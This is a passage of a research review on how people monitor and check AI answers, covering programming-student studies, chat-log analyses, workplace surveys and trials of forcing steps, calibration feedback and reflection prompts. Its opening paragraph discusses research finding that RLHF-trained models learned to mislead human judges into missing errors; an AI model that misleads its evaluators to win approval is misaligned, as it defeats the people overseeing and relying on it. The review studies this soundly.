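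*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* sets out both sides of the disagreement. Wen's team replied that many developers cut texts short to save computing power, and that human raters in a hurry can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with human judges or retrain the model on the programming task. They agree that training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead, but doubt that we can learn much from this experiment about how often ordinary training has that effect. Their criticism does not affect Wen's measurements of the human judges. Judges who were paid more for correct decisions and could see the passage or the code missed more errors after the model's training than before it.

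## Observation and surveys: how people monitor themselves while using AI

In most experiments on judging AI answers, researchers supply the answers and ask people whether each one is right. But someone using a chatbot at work or in a course has to think of checking, decide what to check and know when to stop. Researchers have studied how people do this by watching them work, analysing their chats and asking them about it afterwards.

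### What a chatbot asks of its user

In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023), Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues compare the user to a manager who delegates work to a team. A manager has to know what they want, divide it into tasks they can explain, judge the results, and decide whether to delegate at all. The paper presents no new data and bases its argument on older psychology experiments and early studies of AI users.

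Suppose a teacher who knows no statistics wants to know whether a term of extra lessons helped the school's 40 weakest readers. The teacher gives a chatbot their 80 scores from reading tests taken before and after the lessons. The chatbot treats them as scores from 80 different children and reports a statistically significant improvement.

The analysis should have compared each child's second score with their first. More seriously, the average would probably have risen without any extra lessons, because children read better after another term at school and some of the lowest scorers had just had a bad day.

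| What the teacher has to do | A habit that helps | What takes knowledge of statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Know the goal | Write down the question before asking it | Seeing that "did scores rise?" and "did the lessons raise them?" need different evidence |
| Break up the task | Ask for a plan before the calculation | Knowing that it matters how the school chose the children |
| Improve a poor answer | Change one part of the request at a time | Recognising that the answer is poor |
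| Judge the answer | Compare its numbers with the spreadsheet | Noticing that there is no comparison group |
| Judge one's own judgement | Ask "would I notice if this were wrong?" | Knowing which mistakes are likely |
| Decide whether to use AI | Consider what a mistake would cost | Knowing which analyses chatbots get wrong |

These habits can catch some errors even when the user lacks technical knowledge. A teacher who knows that 40 children took the test can see that an analysis of 80 children is wrong, without having heard of a paired test. But comparing numbers won't reveal that a comparison group is missing. The chatbot might have flagged this problem if the teacher had mentioned that these were the weakest readers, but the teacher had no reason to think that detail mattered. Patients may not mention a stiff neck for the same reason.

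The most useful habit here is asking "would I notice if this were wrong?", because a teacher who answers no can take the AI's analysis to someone who would notice. But a teacher who half remembers a statistics course, and thinks a significant result means the lessons worked, will wrongly answer yes.

People don't necessarily have such habits, either. In one study that Tankelevitch and colleagues review, non-experts tried to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. They drew firm conclusions from a few attempts and avoided effective instructions even after the interviewer had demonstrated them. Psychologists disagree about how far metacognitive skill in one subject carries over to another, so a teacher who monitors their own lesson planning well may not do the same with statistics.

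Two older findings suggest why a chatbot's output may be especially hard to judge. People rate an answer as more likely to be correct if it appears sooner after the question. And the longer they spend on a problem, the less confidence they require before settling for an answer, even when they are allowed to say "I don't know". A full analysis that arrives in seconds might therefore reassure the teacher, who might then lose patience on its third page. Neither experiment used a chatbot, so applying the findings to one is an extrapolation.

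Whether people use AI depends partly on how they rate their own abilities. People with less confidence in their memory use reminders more, even after researchers account for how good their memory is. In a study of logical reasoning with AI advice, poor performers overestimated themselves and relied on the advice too little.

### Watching novice programmers

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in a first programming course write a short program to read a list of numbers and report whether more of them were positive or negative. The students had 35 minutes, with GitHub Copilot suggesting code as they typed and ChatGPT open in a browser. They thought aloud while the researchers tracked their eye movements, then answered questions about how they had worked. The tools are long out of date, but the method can reveal behaviour that people don't report.

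Twenty of the 21 students finished, although ten had difficulties such as solving the wrong problem or losing track of where they were. In an earlier version of the study without AI, 11 of 31 students failed to finish, and all 11 realised that they couldn't solve the problem. With AI, nine of the ten struggling students ended up with a working program, so they didn't have a failed attempt as a sign that something was wrong.

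Prather and colleagues think most of the ten students believed they understood more than they did. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from what the students said and did, and did not test it by asking the students to write a similar program without AI afterwards.

An AI suggestion can hide a student's misunderstanding of the task. One student had to write a program that accepted a list of numbers of any length. Copilot suggested five variables for storing the numbers, and the student kept four because the example in the instructions had four numbers. The resulting code could handle only four numbers, but the student said, "That looks like that's it!" The student would have handed it in if the course's automatic marking system had not run 25 tests, of which the program passed one.

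ChatGPT later gave this student four useful points about what was wrong, but the eye tracker showed that the student skipped them and went straight to the corrected code. Another student asked ChatGPT for instructions without the full answer and got six steps followed by some code. The student read only the first step, then copied the code.

The 11 students without difficulties also used AI. One chose sensible names for the variables, carefully read two long suggestions from Copilot, accepted both and finished in five minutes. Another rejected 18 of 20 suggestions and finished in about seven minutes. Both knew what they wanted before Copilot offered it. Prather and colleagues connect this with computer scientist Marvin Minsky's idea of "negative expertise", or knowledge of what doesn't work. Dunning likewise found that people who knew more science were better mainly at rejecting false headlines.

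The share of suggestions people accept is a poor guide to how well they judge them. Prather and colleagues report that struggling students accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 24.5% for the others. Averaging their figures for individual students instead gives 32.5% and 25.1%, apparently because they counted one struggling student in the wrong group. With so few students, the gap could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten struggling students accepted a smaller share of suggestions than the average for the others.

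The students' professor, one of the researchers, had often used class time to discuss unhelpful or incorrect answers from both tools. Without a comparison class, we can't tell whether these discussions helped, but they didn't prevent the problems.

### "Metacognitive laziness"

A common worry is that people who can ask a chatbot will stop monitoring their own work. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) called this "metacognitive laziness" and looked for signs of it in an experiment with 117 university students. The students spent up to two hours reading about education and AI and writing an essay in English, their second language, then had an hour to revise it. The researchers randomly assigned them to revise with GPT-4, with a human writing expert, with automatic writing tools or without extra help, and recorded their clicks and keystrokes.

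Students with GPT-4 improved their essays by about two points more than each of the other groups. But they did no better on tests of what they had learned about AI in education and whether they could apply it to healthcare.

The evidence that these students had become lazy is weaker. While revising, they planned and monitored their work about as much as students without help, and they looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often. But they did things in a different order. They tended to move back and forth between their essay and ChatGPT, while students without help went back to the reading materials and instructions. Students with a human expert did not show the same back-and-forth pattern, so just having someone to ask doesn't seem to explain it.

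But clicks are an indirect measure of thought. Fan and colleagues counted opening the instructions as a sign that students were working out what the task required, and classed conversations with ChatGPT or the expert as "other". A student who asked ChatGPT whether a paragraph met the marking criteria was arguably evaluating the essay, but the message itself would have counted as "other". Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no targeted measure of metacognitive laziness, and they write that AI may "potentially trigger" it.

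*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) is less cautious. It cites a randomised study, apparently this one, as indicating that frequent use of AI can foster metacognitive laziness, and adds that handing such thinking over to AI can also stunt motivation. Fan's students had ChatGPT for only one hour, so the experiment can't show the effect of frequent use. Their motivation also did not differ significantly from that of the other participants.

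### What chat logs can and can't show

Logs record what people do when no experimenter is present. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations (12,650 messages) from courses in biochemistry, medical science, data science and computer science. In 400 of the conversations, students used tutors designed to guide them with questions and hints. The other 100 came from a computer science course with an unrestricted assistant.

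A language model classified 92% of the conversations with the unrestricted assistant as mainly seeking answers and 2% as exploratory. For conversations with the tutors, the figures were 66.5% and 15.5%. The courses differed in many other ways, so the lack of restrictions may not explain the difference. The categories are also hard to apply. When two people sorted a sample of the conversations, they agreed exactly on 59% of them.

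Students who ask for an answer may still check it, but Kobler and colleagues did not measure checking. Their score for learning orientation is low when students mostly ask for answers, so it can be low even for students who monitor themselves well. A tool for practising past exam questions had the lowest score, 13 out of 100, slightly below the unrestricted assistant's 15. Yet, as Kobler and colleagues point out, students who test themselves with exam questions are finding out what they don't know.

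According to the paper's abstract, students also paste in assignment questions word for word and ask for solutions. Participants in the logic experiment by Fernandes and colleagues mostly did something similar, but the evidence on students is mixed. Human raters saw no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they read. For the exam-practice tool, the automatic method flagged 72% of conversations, while the human raters flagged only 7%.

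Students' satisfaction ratings would not have shown how they used AI. In a separate set of 100 rated conversations, students were about equally satisfied whether they had explored a subject or just collected answers (the correlation between satisfaction and learning orientation was −0.02).

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring how people check AI answers, and covers a wider range of uses. Anthropic used a model to look for 11 kinds of behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or code, in 12% of the conversations, and the researchers compared these with the rest.

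| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| User clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| User specified a format | +14.5 |
| User pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| User checked facts | −3.7 |
| User questioned the reasoning | −3.1 |

Users therefore put more effort into telling Claude what they wanted, but visibly checked the results less. Anthropic suggests that a polished result may look as if it needs no checking. But accuracy may also matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing a page, and people may have checked the work elsewhere. The log doesn't show whether someone ran the code on their own computer.

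Anthropic also found that users who built on Claude's earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as users who didn't, and advises people to stay in the conversation. The finding supports this advice less than it seems to, because questioning a reply is one way of building on it, and a longer conversation gives people more chances to do so. The logs also don't record which users were novices or which of Claude's answers were wrong, so we can't tell from them whether the checking worked.

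### What workers say about their own checking

Some checks leave no trace in a log, so researchers have to ask people about them. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants described real tasks, usually three each, and the researchers kept 936 examples. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of these (59%).

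That figure covers more than checking answers, because critical thinking could also include setting a goal, rewording a prompt or changing the tone of an email. In written comments, 125 of the 319 people (39%) described testing output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 (36%) described comparing an answer with other sources or with what they already knew. Only 23 (7%) described checking the sources that the AI cited. The same person could appear in more than one group, and some people probably made checks they didn't mention.

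For each task, participants also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues estimated how each rating related to the odds that someone reported critical thinking, holding the other ratings and several personal characteristics constant. If a rating has coefficient b, one more point of confidence multiplies those odds by e^b.

| Confidence in | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
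|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| One's own ability to do it without AI | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| One's own ability to evaluate the AI's output | 0.31 | 1.36 |

If someone had a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking, a similar person with one more point of confidence in the AI would have a chance of about 43%. With one more point of confidence in their own ability to do the task instead, the chance would be about 66%. General trust in AI made no difference once the model included these ratings, so what mattered was people's confidence in the AI at that particular task.

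Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a chess experiment in which people's confidence in themselves, but not their confidence in the AI, predicted how much they relied on it. In Lee's survey, confidence in the AI had the stronger relationship. The two results may not conflict, since the experiment measured people's behavior in chess and the survey collected their own reports about much more varied work.

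The survey also does not show that confidence in AI makes people careless. Someone who has seen ChatGPT correct hundreds of emails without trouble has good reason to trust it with the next one and spend their time on something else. Many participants gave similar reasons. 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, and 55 said that the task was trivial. Another 44 said they lacked time, including one salesperson who had a daily quota and feared losing their job if they missed it.

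Fifty-eight people (18%) mentioned that the AI's answers were difficult to inspect, for example because they didn't know the subject. One wrote that it is hard to tell whether an answer is correct when the topic is unfamiliar, such as a translation or a maths problem. This person knew that they lacked the knowledge to judge the answer. Someone who mistakenly thought they could judge it would not have reported any difficulty, so the survey probably undercounts the people the double curse affects most.

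### Why people can't easily report how well they checked

Self-reports are weak evidence about many kinds of behaviour, and the double curse adds a specific reason to distrust them here. People can't report accurately unless they know whether their check could have caught the mistake. The teacher might reread the analysis, look up "statistically significant", find that the chatbot used the term correctly, and sincerely report having thought critically. A statistician who noticed the missing comparison group would give the same survey answer.

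A survey that records only whether people checked an AI's answers can miss differences in how many errors they catch. Suppose 60% of novices and 60% of experts truthfully say they checked. If the novices' checks catch 10% of errors and the experts' catch 60%, novices as a group catch 6% of errors and experts catch 36%.

Confidence ratings have the same problem. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that self-confidence may not match actual expertise. The survey didn't test what participants knew, so it can't show whether self-confidence is linked to critical thinking because people who know more check more, or because people with a high opinion of themselves claim both to be capable and to have been careful.

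Prather and colleagues could compare what their students said with recordings of what they did. One student, who had got stuck and used ChatGPT to supply the solution, said it had helped "validate my initial problem solving". Another said Copilot only completes what "you would already type", but had eventually deleted all their own code and pasted in a program from ChatGPT. Both students had struggled with the task, as we would expect from the double curse.

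A third student, who had no difficulties, said of Copilot, "I didn't use it, I try not to." But in the recording, this student typed out several of its suggestions character by character. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain this. Perhaps the student had already intended to write those lines, or didn't notice where they came from. Skilled people may also not mention checks that have become automatic, so surveys could understate how much experts check and overstate how well novices do.

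Asking people how they checked an AI's answer reveals somewhat more than asking whether they did. One nurse in Lee's survey had used ChatGPT to write a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients, and compared it with the hospital's guidelines on managing diabetes. An outsider can see that this was a sensible check, but only someone who knows what was wrong with the leaflet can say whether the nurse caught it.

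## Trials of ways to improve self-monitoring during AI use

People may catch some of an AI's mistakes if they stop to ask "would I notice if this were wrong?", but few seem to do so. Researchers have therefore tried designing software that makes people pause, correcting people's opinions of their own ability, and prompting them to reflect. They usually count a trial as a success if people become less overconfident or follow bad advice less often.

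Neither result proves that people got better at finding errors. A warning that lowered someone's confidence in every answer from 90% to 70% might correct their overconfidence without showing them which answers to recheck. To help people find errors, an intervention has to make them doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

### Making people answer or wait first

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

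Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps before ChatGPT was released. People saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer before seeing it. The analysis covered 199 people, and the three forcing steps did about equally well.

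| Share of choices that picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion shown after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With a forcing step, people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time instead of 64%. Part of this drop was general doubt, because the figures imply that they also followed its right choices less often, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. But the drop was roughly three times as large for wrong choices, so they got better at telling right choices from wrong ones. If we treat each decision as a yes or no, the AUC rose from about 0.54 to 0.6.

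That wasn't enough to raise accuracy across all the meals. People also rated the system as more complex when it had a forcing step (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 without one). People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them, because those who most trusted the system or wanted to use it tended to do worse when it was wrong.

The most important result in the table for novices is that people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the meals that the AI got wrong. Many of those who followed a bad suggestion could therefore have done better alone. The forcing steps recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy, because a pause helped people use knowledge that they already had. A pause wouldn't help someone who has never learned which foods contain carbohydrates.

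Research with generative AI raises a doubt about the version with the button. In the first study in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence was less closely related to accuracy among people who had asked for AI advice. In the second study, merely seeing advice made no such difference. The paper suggests that deciding to rely on advice weakens the relationship between confidence and accuracy. This explanation is uncertain because people who asked for advice may have known less to begin with, and each participant completed only four tasks.

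### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

People decide whether to take an AI's advice partly by how sure they are of their own answer. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to match people's confidence more closely to their accuracy. Participants read eight facts about an American, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and guessed whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

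The team first compared three methods with an ordinary version of the task. All 241 participants in this comparison worked without AI.

| Method | What people did | Calibration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Named facts that favoured the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Improved | More mental effort |
| Betting | Staked up to ten coins on each guess | No clear change | A small sum of money |
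| Feedback | Made 20 extra guesses, then saw the answers and a chart of their own calibration | Improved | Extra time, and cases with known answers |

All three groups also guessed more accurately than the comparison group. The comparison group had the worst calibration, yet its members were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people in the "think the opposite" and feedback groups.

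Ma and colleagues then tried the feedback method with 117 people helped by an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Those who had received feedback were better calibrated, made fewer mistakes when the AI was right, and ended up more accurate than the AI alone. But they made about as many mistakes as the others when the AI was wrong, and they were not significantly better at settling on the right answer when their first guess differed from the AI's. There were only two possible answers, so in those cases either the person or the AI had to be right, which makes this comparison close to a direct test of discrimination.

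The feedback seems to have made people choose between their own answer and the AI's by going with the more confident one. That is a sensible rule except when the AI is confident but wrong, or hesitant but right. In those cases, people who had received feedback made more errors than people who hadn't.

Some of the benefit probably came from practice. The feedback group had seen the answers to 20 extra cases, and their first guesses, made before they saw the AI's, were more accurate than the other group's. They may simply have learned more about who earns what. Each person saw only about five wrong answers from the AI, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate improvement in spotting them.

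### When the AI displays its confidence

An AI's stated confidence should help people spot its weaker answers. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged answers better when the wording matched the model's real confidence.

Ma and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a separate study of 94 people, 50 of whom could see the AI's confidence. This confidence was reliable, as the AI was right on nine of the ten cases where its confidence averaged 90% and six of the ten where it averaged 60%. Those 50 people made fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong but more when it was right, and their overall accuracy didn't improve. They seem to have become more sceptical of the AI in general.

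The confidence an AI displays can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people 120 questions each, of the same kind about income. People answered 40 alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. For each question in the AI round, people gave their own guess and confidence before they saw the AI's.

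During the middle stage, people's average confidence in their own guesses moved towards the AI's. In the last stage, without the AI, their confidence was still closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. It made no clear difference whether the AI had advised them, shared the decision or decided alone. Their accuracy hardly changed and averaged 64% over the three stages.

This can do harm even if the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time and feels 70% sure on a typical question. If the AI disagrees and is 75% sure, this person accepts its answer. After working through 40 questions with an AI that is usually about 80% sure, the person feels 77% sure and rejects the same advice, although they have learned nothing about incomes. In the middle stage of the experiment, 201 of the 270 people were, like this person, already too confident but less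 confident than the AI.

Before the AI appeared, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). Afterwards, accuracy and confidence were not significantly related. This comparison is between people, so it doesn't show whether each person could still tell their better guesses from their worse ones.

Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's confidence, so there was no control group. Some of the shift may have come from practice, or from working with any AI at all. Li and colleagues point out that people who were initially more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general boost in confidence wouldn't explain. But regression to the mean could explain it, so this is weak evidence that participants were following the AI.

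Immediate feedback on each answer reduced the shift. In the group that got this feedback, the change that remained after the AI was removed was not statistically significant. Ordinary chatbot users seldom get such feedback.

Koch recommends that users make a prediction before they see the AI's reasoning, so that they have an independent sign of their own competence. Li's participants always answered first, and their confidence still shifted. So answering first may help people use what they know on a particular question without stopping their overall view of their own competence from shifting.

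Li and colleagues also suggest giving overconfident people an AI that expresses less confidence, but they did not test this. Adjusting the displayed confidence to suit the user would make it a worse guide to whether the answer is right.

### Showing people their own overestimation

Overconfident people may trust AI too much, but they may also ignore it when it is right. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied this with 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic problems, first alone and then after seeing an AI's advice. The AI was right on four of every six problems. After the first six, people estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help.

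When their first answer differed from the AI's, people who overestimated their score switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who estimated correctly. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating their own ability leads people to rely too little on AI. But rejecting the AI's advice could also lead to overestimation. Because the AI was usually right, people who rejected its advice tended to get lower scores, and people with lower scores are more likely to have overestimated them.

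About half the participants then did a short tutorial of four more problems. When they chose wrongly, they saw the right answer and an explanation of why theirs was wrong. The others did the same four problems without these corrections. Everyone finished with six new problems.

| People who took the tutorial | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Had underestimated their score (37) | 73% | 55% |
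| Had overestimated their score (50) | 46% | 51% |

The average error in these 87 people's self-assessments fell from 1.67 questions out of six before the tutorial to 1.14 after it. But the tutorial appeared to help the overestimators only a little and to seriously harm the underestimators. He and colleagues suggest that it may have persuaded the underestimators that they were better than the AI, or put them off the AI by showing them its mistakes.

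Regression to the mean could produce much of the same pattern, because the researchers sorted people by their results on just six questions. Many of the underestimators would probably have scored lower the second time even without a tutorial. The improvement in self-assessment is also doubtful, because this analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, the only people who couldn't improve.

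The fairest test compares people assigned to the tutorial with people assigned to go without it. In this comparison, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or on how well people used the AI's advice on the last six problems. The tutorial took little time, though the researchers had to write an explanation for every option by hand. They now recommend tutorials that show people their own strengths and weaknesses as well as the AI's. This is a reasonable idea, but the trial did not test it.

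### Explanations that differ from the user's reasoning

The trial by He and colleagues also tested explanations by showing half the participants highlights on the parts of the text that had most influenced the AI. The highlights didn't significantly improve participants' self-assessment or their use of the advice, perhaps because they still had to work out what the highlighted phrases proved.

von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Knowing (Not) to Know* with explanations that let people compare the AI's reasoning with their own. They ran one experiment with 149 German estate agents, who predicted the asking prices of apartments, and another with 200 finance and insurance professionals, who predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. For each case, people either made the prediction themselves or handed it to an AI, whose prediction they wouldn't see until the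 end. Before starting, half the design's conditions gave people charts of how each fact about a case affected the AI's predictions, along with three examples. The other condition gave no explanation.

People who saw the charts judged more accurately how well they could do the task. They handed more cases to the AI and chose better which ones to hand over. This happened mainly when the charts showed that the AI's reasoning differed from their own.

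For example, a loan officer who has never paid much attention to whether an applicant is a new client might see from the charts that the AI gives this a lot of weight. The officer may then start to doubt their judgement of new clients, and hand those cases to the AI while keeping the rest. That would improve discrimination, because the doubt falls on the cases where the officer is weakest.

The evidence that doubt was this selective is mixed. The earlier working-paper version of *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports that the match between people's confidence and their performance improved only partly, and warns that the explanations may lower confidence even when people are doing well. If the officer was right to ignore whether clients were new, the same chart would also undermine a sound judgement.

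Novices may benefit less from this method than professionals, because users need some idea of what makes a loan risky before they can notice that the AI assesses risk differently. The participants also judged their own ability and never had to decide whether a particular AI answer was right. And a chatbot's written explanation differs greatly from a chart of how a prediction model uses its data. In Steyvers's experiments, longer explanations from language models increased people's trust without helping them find the errors.

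### Prompts to reflect, predict or explain

*Designing Against Deskilling* is the most informative recent trial of reflection with generative AI. In August 2026, 704 people practised fraction arithmetic on ten exercises, then took a six-question test without AI. Most practised with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only if asked.

After each exercise, some people got a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding next time. Others earned fewer points the more help they requested. A correct answer earned ten points if they had asked only for general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. A fourth AI group got both the messages and the points scheme.

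| Group | Exercises on which people requested the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and messages | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points scheme | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, messages and points scheme | 10% | 64% |

The messages reduced requests for full answers and improved test scores, although both results were only just significant on the planned one-sided tests. The messages seem to have worked by breaking a habit. After requesting a full answer, people who got the messages requested another on the next exercise 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people who didn't get them. The points scheme made people use the assistant less but did not significantly improve their scores, and people under the scheme reported more mental effort than those who got the messages.

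The messages seem to have improved people's control of their AI use without clearly improving their monitoring of what they knew, since the groups did not differ significantly in AUC or in how well they predicted their scores. The trial also can't show whether such messages help people catch an AI's mistakes, because the researchers had refined the assistant until its arithmetic was reliable.

Other trials have tested reflection in settings closer to everyday AI use. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), people searched with Perplexity, an AI search engine, while cues encouraged them to think about their own thinking. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025) combined reflection with AI-generated hints for programming students, and its title suggests that reflection may make students less satisfied. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches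 for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) compares two ways of making learners more aware of how they think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tests forcing steps in AI-assisted writing and examines trust, over-reliance and how critically people feel they have thought.

People can think more critically without finding more errors. The teacher with the reading scores could reflect carefully when prompted and still miss the lack of a comparison group. Reflection trials therefore need to include some wrong AI answers and measure how often people flag those as wrong and how often they mistakenly flag correct ones.

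Asking people to explain an AI's answer in their own words seems promising because, as with solving a problem, getting stuck shows them a gap in their understanding. But people can also fluently explain a wrong answer, especially if the chatbot has just given them an explanation to paraphrase.

Bastani's field experiment, the trial that most resembles a test of explaining back, may not have tested it. Koch writes that the experiment's more protective mathematics tutor made students set out their reasoning before it revealed answers, but *Designing Against Deskilling* describes a tutor that held back full answers and encouraged hints and guiding questions. If the second description is right, the experiment supports giving hints and provides little evidence about explaining back. Either way, it measured how well students did mathematics, not whether they could spot the tutor's errors. These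 trials therefore leave explaining back untested as a way to improve that skill.

### Asking why one might be wrong

In the interview with Nautilus, Dunning advises stopping before an important decision to ask why you might be wrong. A group can do this with a "pre-mortem", imagining that its plan has failed badly and working out why. Doctors do something similar when they list other conditions that would fit a patient's symptoms.

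Ma and colleagues tried a "think the opposite" method, inspired by pre-mortems, that is very close to Dunning's advice. It improved people's accuracy and calibration when they worked without AI. For the trial with AI, the team chose the feedback method instead, partly because thinking the opposite was harder work for participants. So their results don't show whether Dunning's advice helps people judge an AI's answers.

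*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* says earlier research showed that people rely less on bad AI suggestions if they have to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. That description is mistaken if it refers to the experiment with the meals, as the paper's account of the drawbacks suggests. Participants in that experiment clicked, waited or answered first, and nobody asked them to find fault with the AI.

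It was also easy to think of the opposite in the income task because there was only one other answer. When there are more, asking why an answer might be wrong helps only people who know enough to come up with the right alternative. A doctor knows the other explanations for a swollen calf, but a patient who asks why "pulled muscle" might be wrong may think of a bruise or an insect bite, find neither convincing, and feel more certain than before.

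A novice could instead ask the chatbot what else could cause these symptoms and how a doctor would tell the causes apart. Like the AI-written critiques that some researchers have tried, this might bring up a danger the patient had never heard of. These trials did not test this approach, and the patient would still have to judge how seriously to take each possibility.

### Teaching the subject first

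If people miss errors because they lack knowledge, teaching them should help. Ten minutes of training was enough for Kruger and Dunning's students to recognise their own mistakes on the card puzzles. Similar training might help users recognise an AI's mistakes, even if they don't learn enough to do the whole task alone.

The closest tests with AI are trials that aimed to correct people's confidence but also taught them something about the task. He's tutorial explained four logic problems and did not significantly improve accuracy on the next six. Ma's feedback session gave people the answers to 20 income questions, and their own guesses improved. The results may differ because a few patterns, such as the effects of education and working hours, help with many income guesses, whereas each logic problem requires working through a different argument.

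Other researchers have taught people about the AI instead of the subject. He and colleagues describe two such studies by Chiang and others. In one, lessons on how machine learning works reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task, but made no difference to those who were bad at it. The double curse would predict this, because knowing that an AI makes mistakes is most useful to someone who can recognise them. In the other, a brief session taught people that a model may do worse on data unlike its training data, and they then relied on it less in such cases. A novice can use such a warning without knowing the subject, provided they can tell which cases it applies to.

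A trial could directly test whether teaching helps people spot the mistake in the teacher's reading data, a missing comparison group. Researchers would randomly assign people who know no statistics to spend ten minutes learning why a study needs a comparison group, practising general reflection, or doing something unrelated. Everyone would then judge the same mixture of sound and faulty AI analyses. If the double curse is right, the statistics lesson should help people catch more missing comparison groups while wrongly flagging few additional sound analyses. General reflection might make people more suspicious of all the analyses, whether sound or faulty.

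Such a trial should also include mistakes that the lesson didn't cover, such as the chatbot treating 40 children as 80. Students who had taken Dunning's course on psychology and law were more likely than others to claim to know concepts that didn't exist. People who have just learned to spot one statistical error may likewise approve an analysis too readily because it doesn't contain that error.
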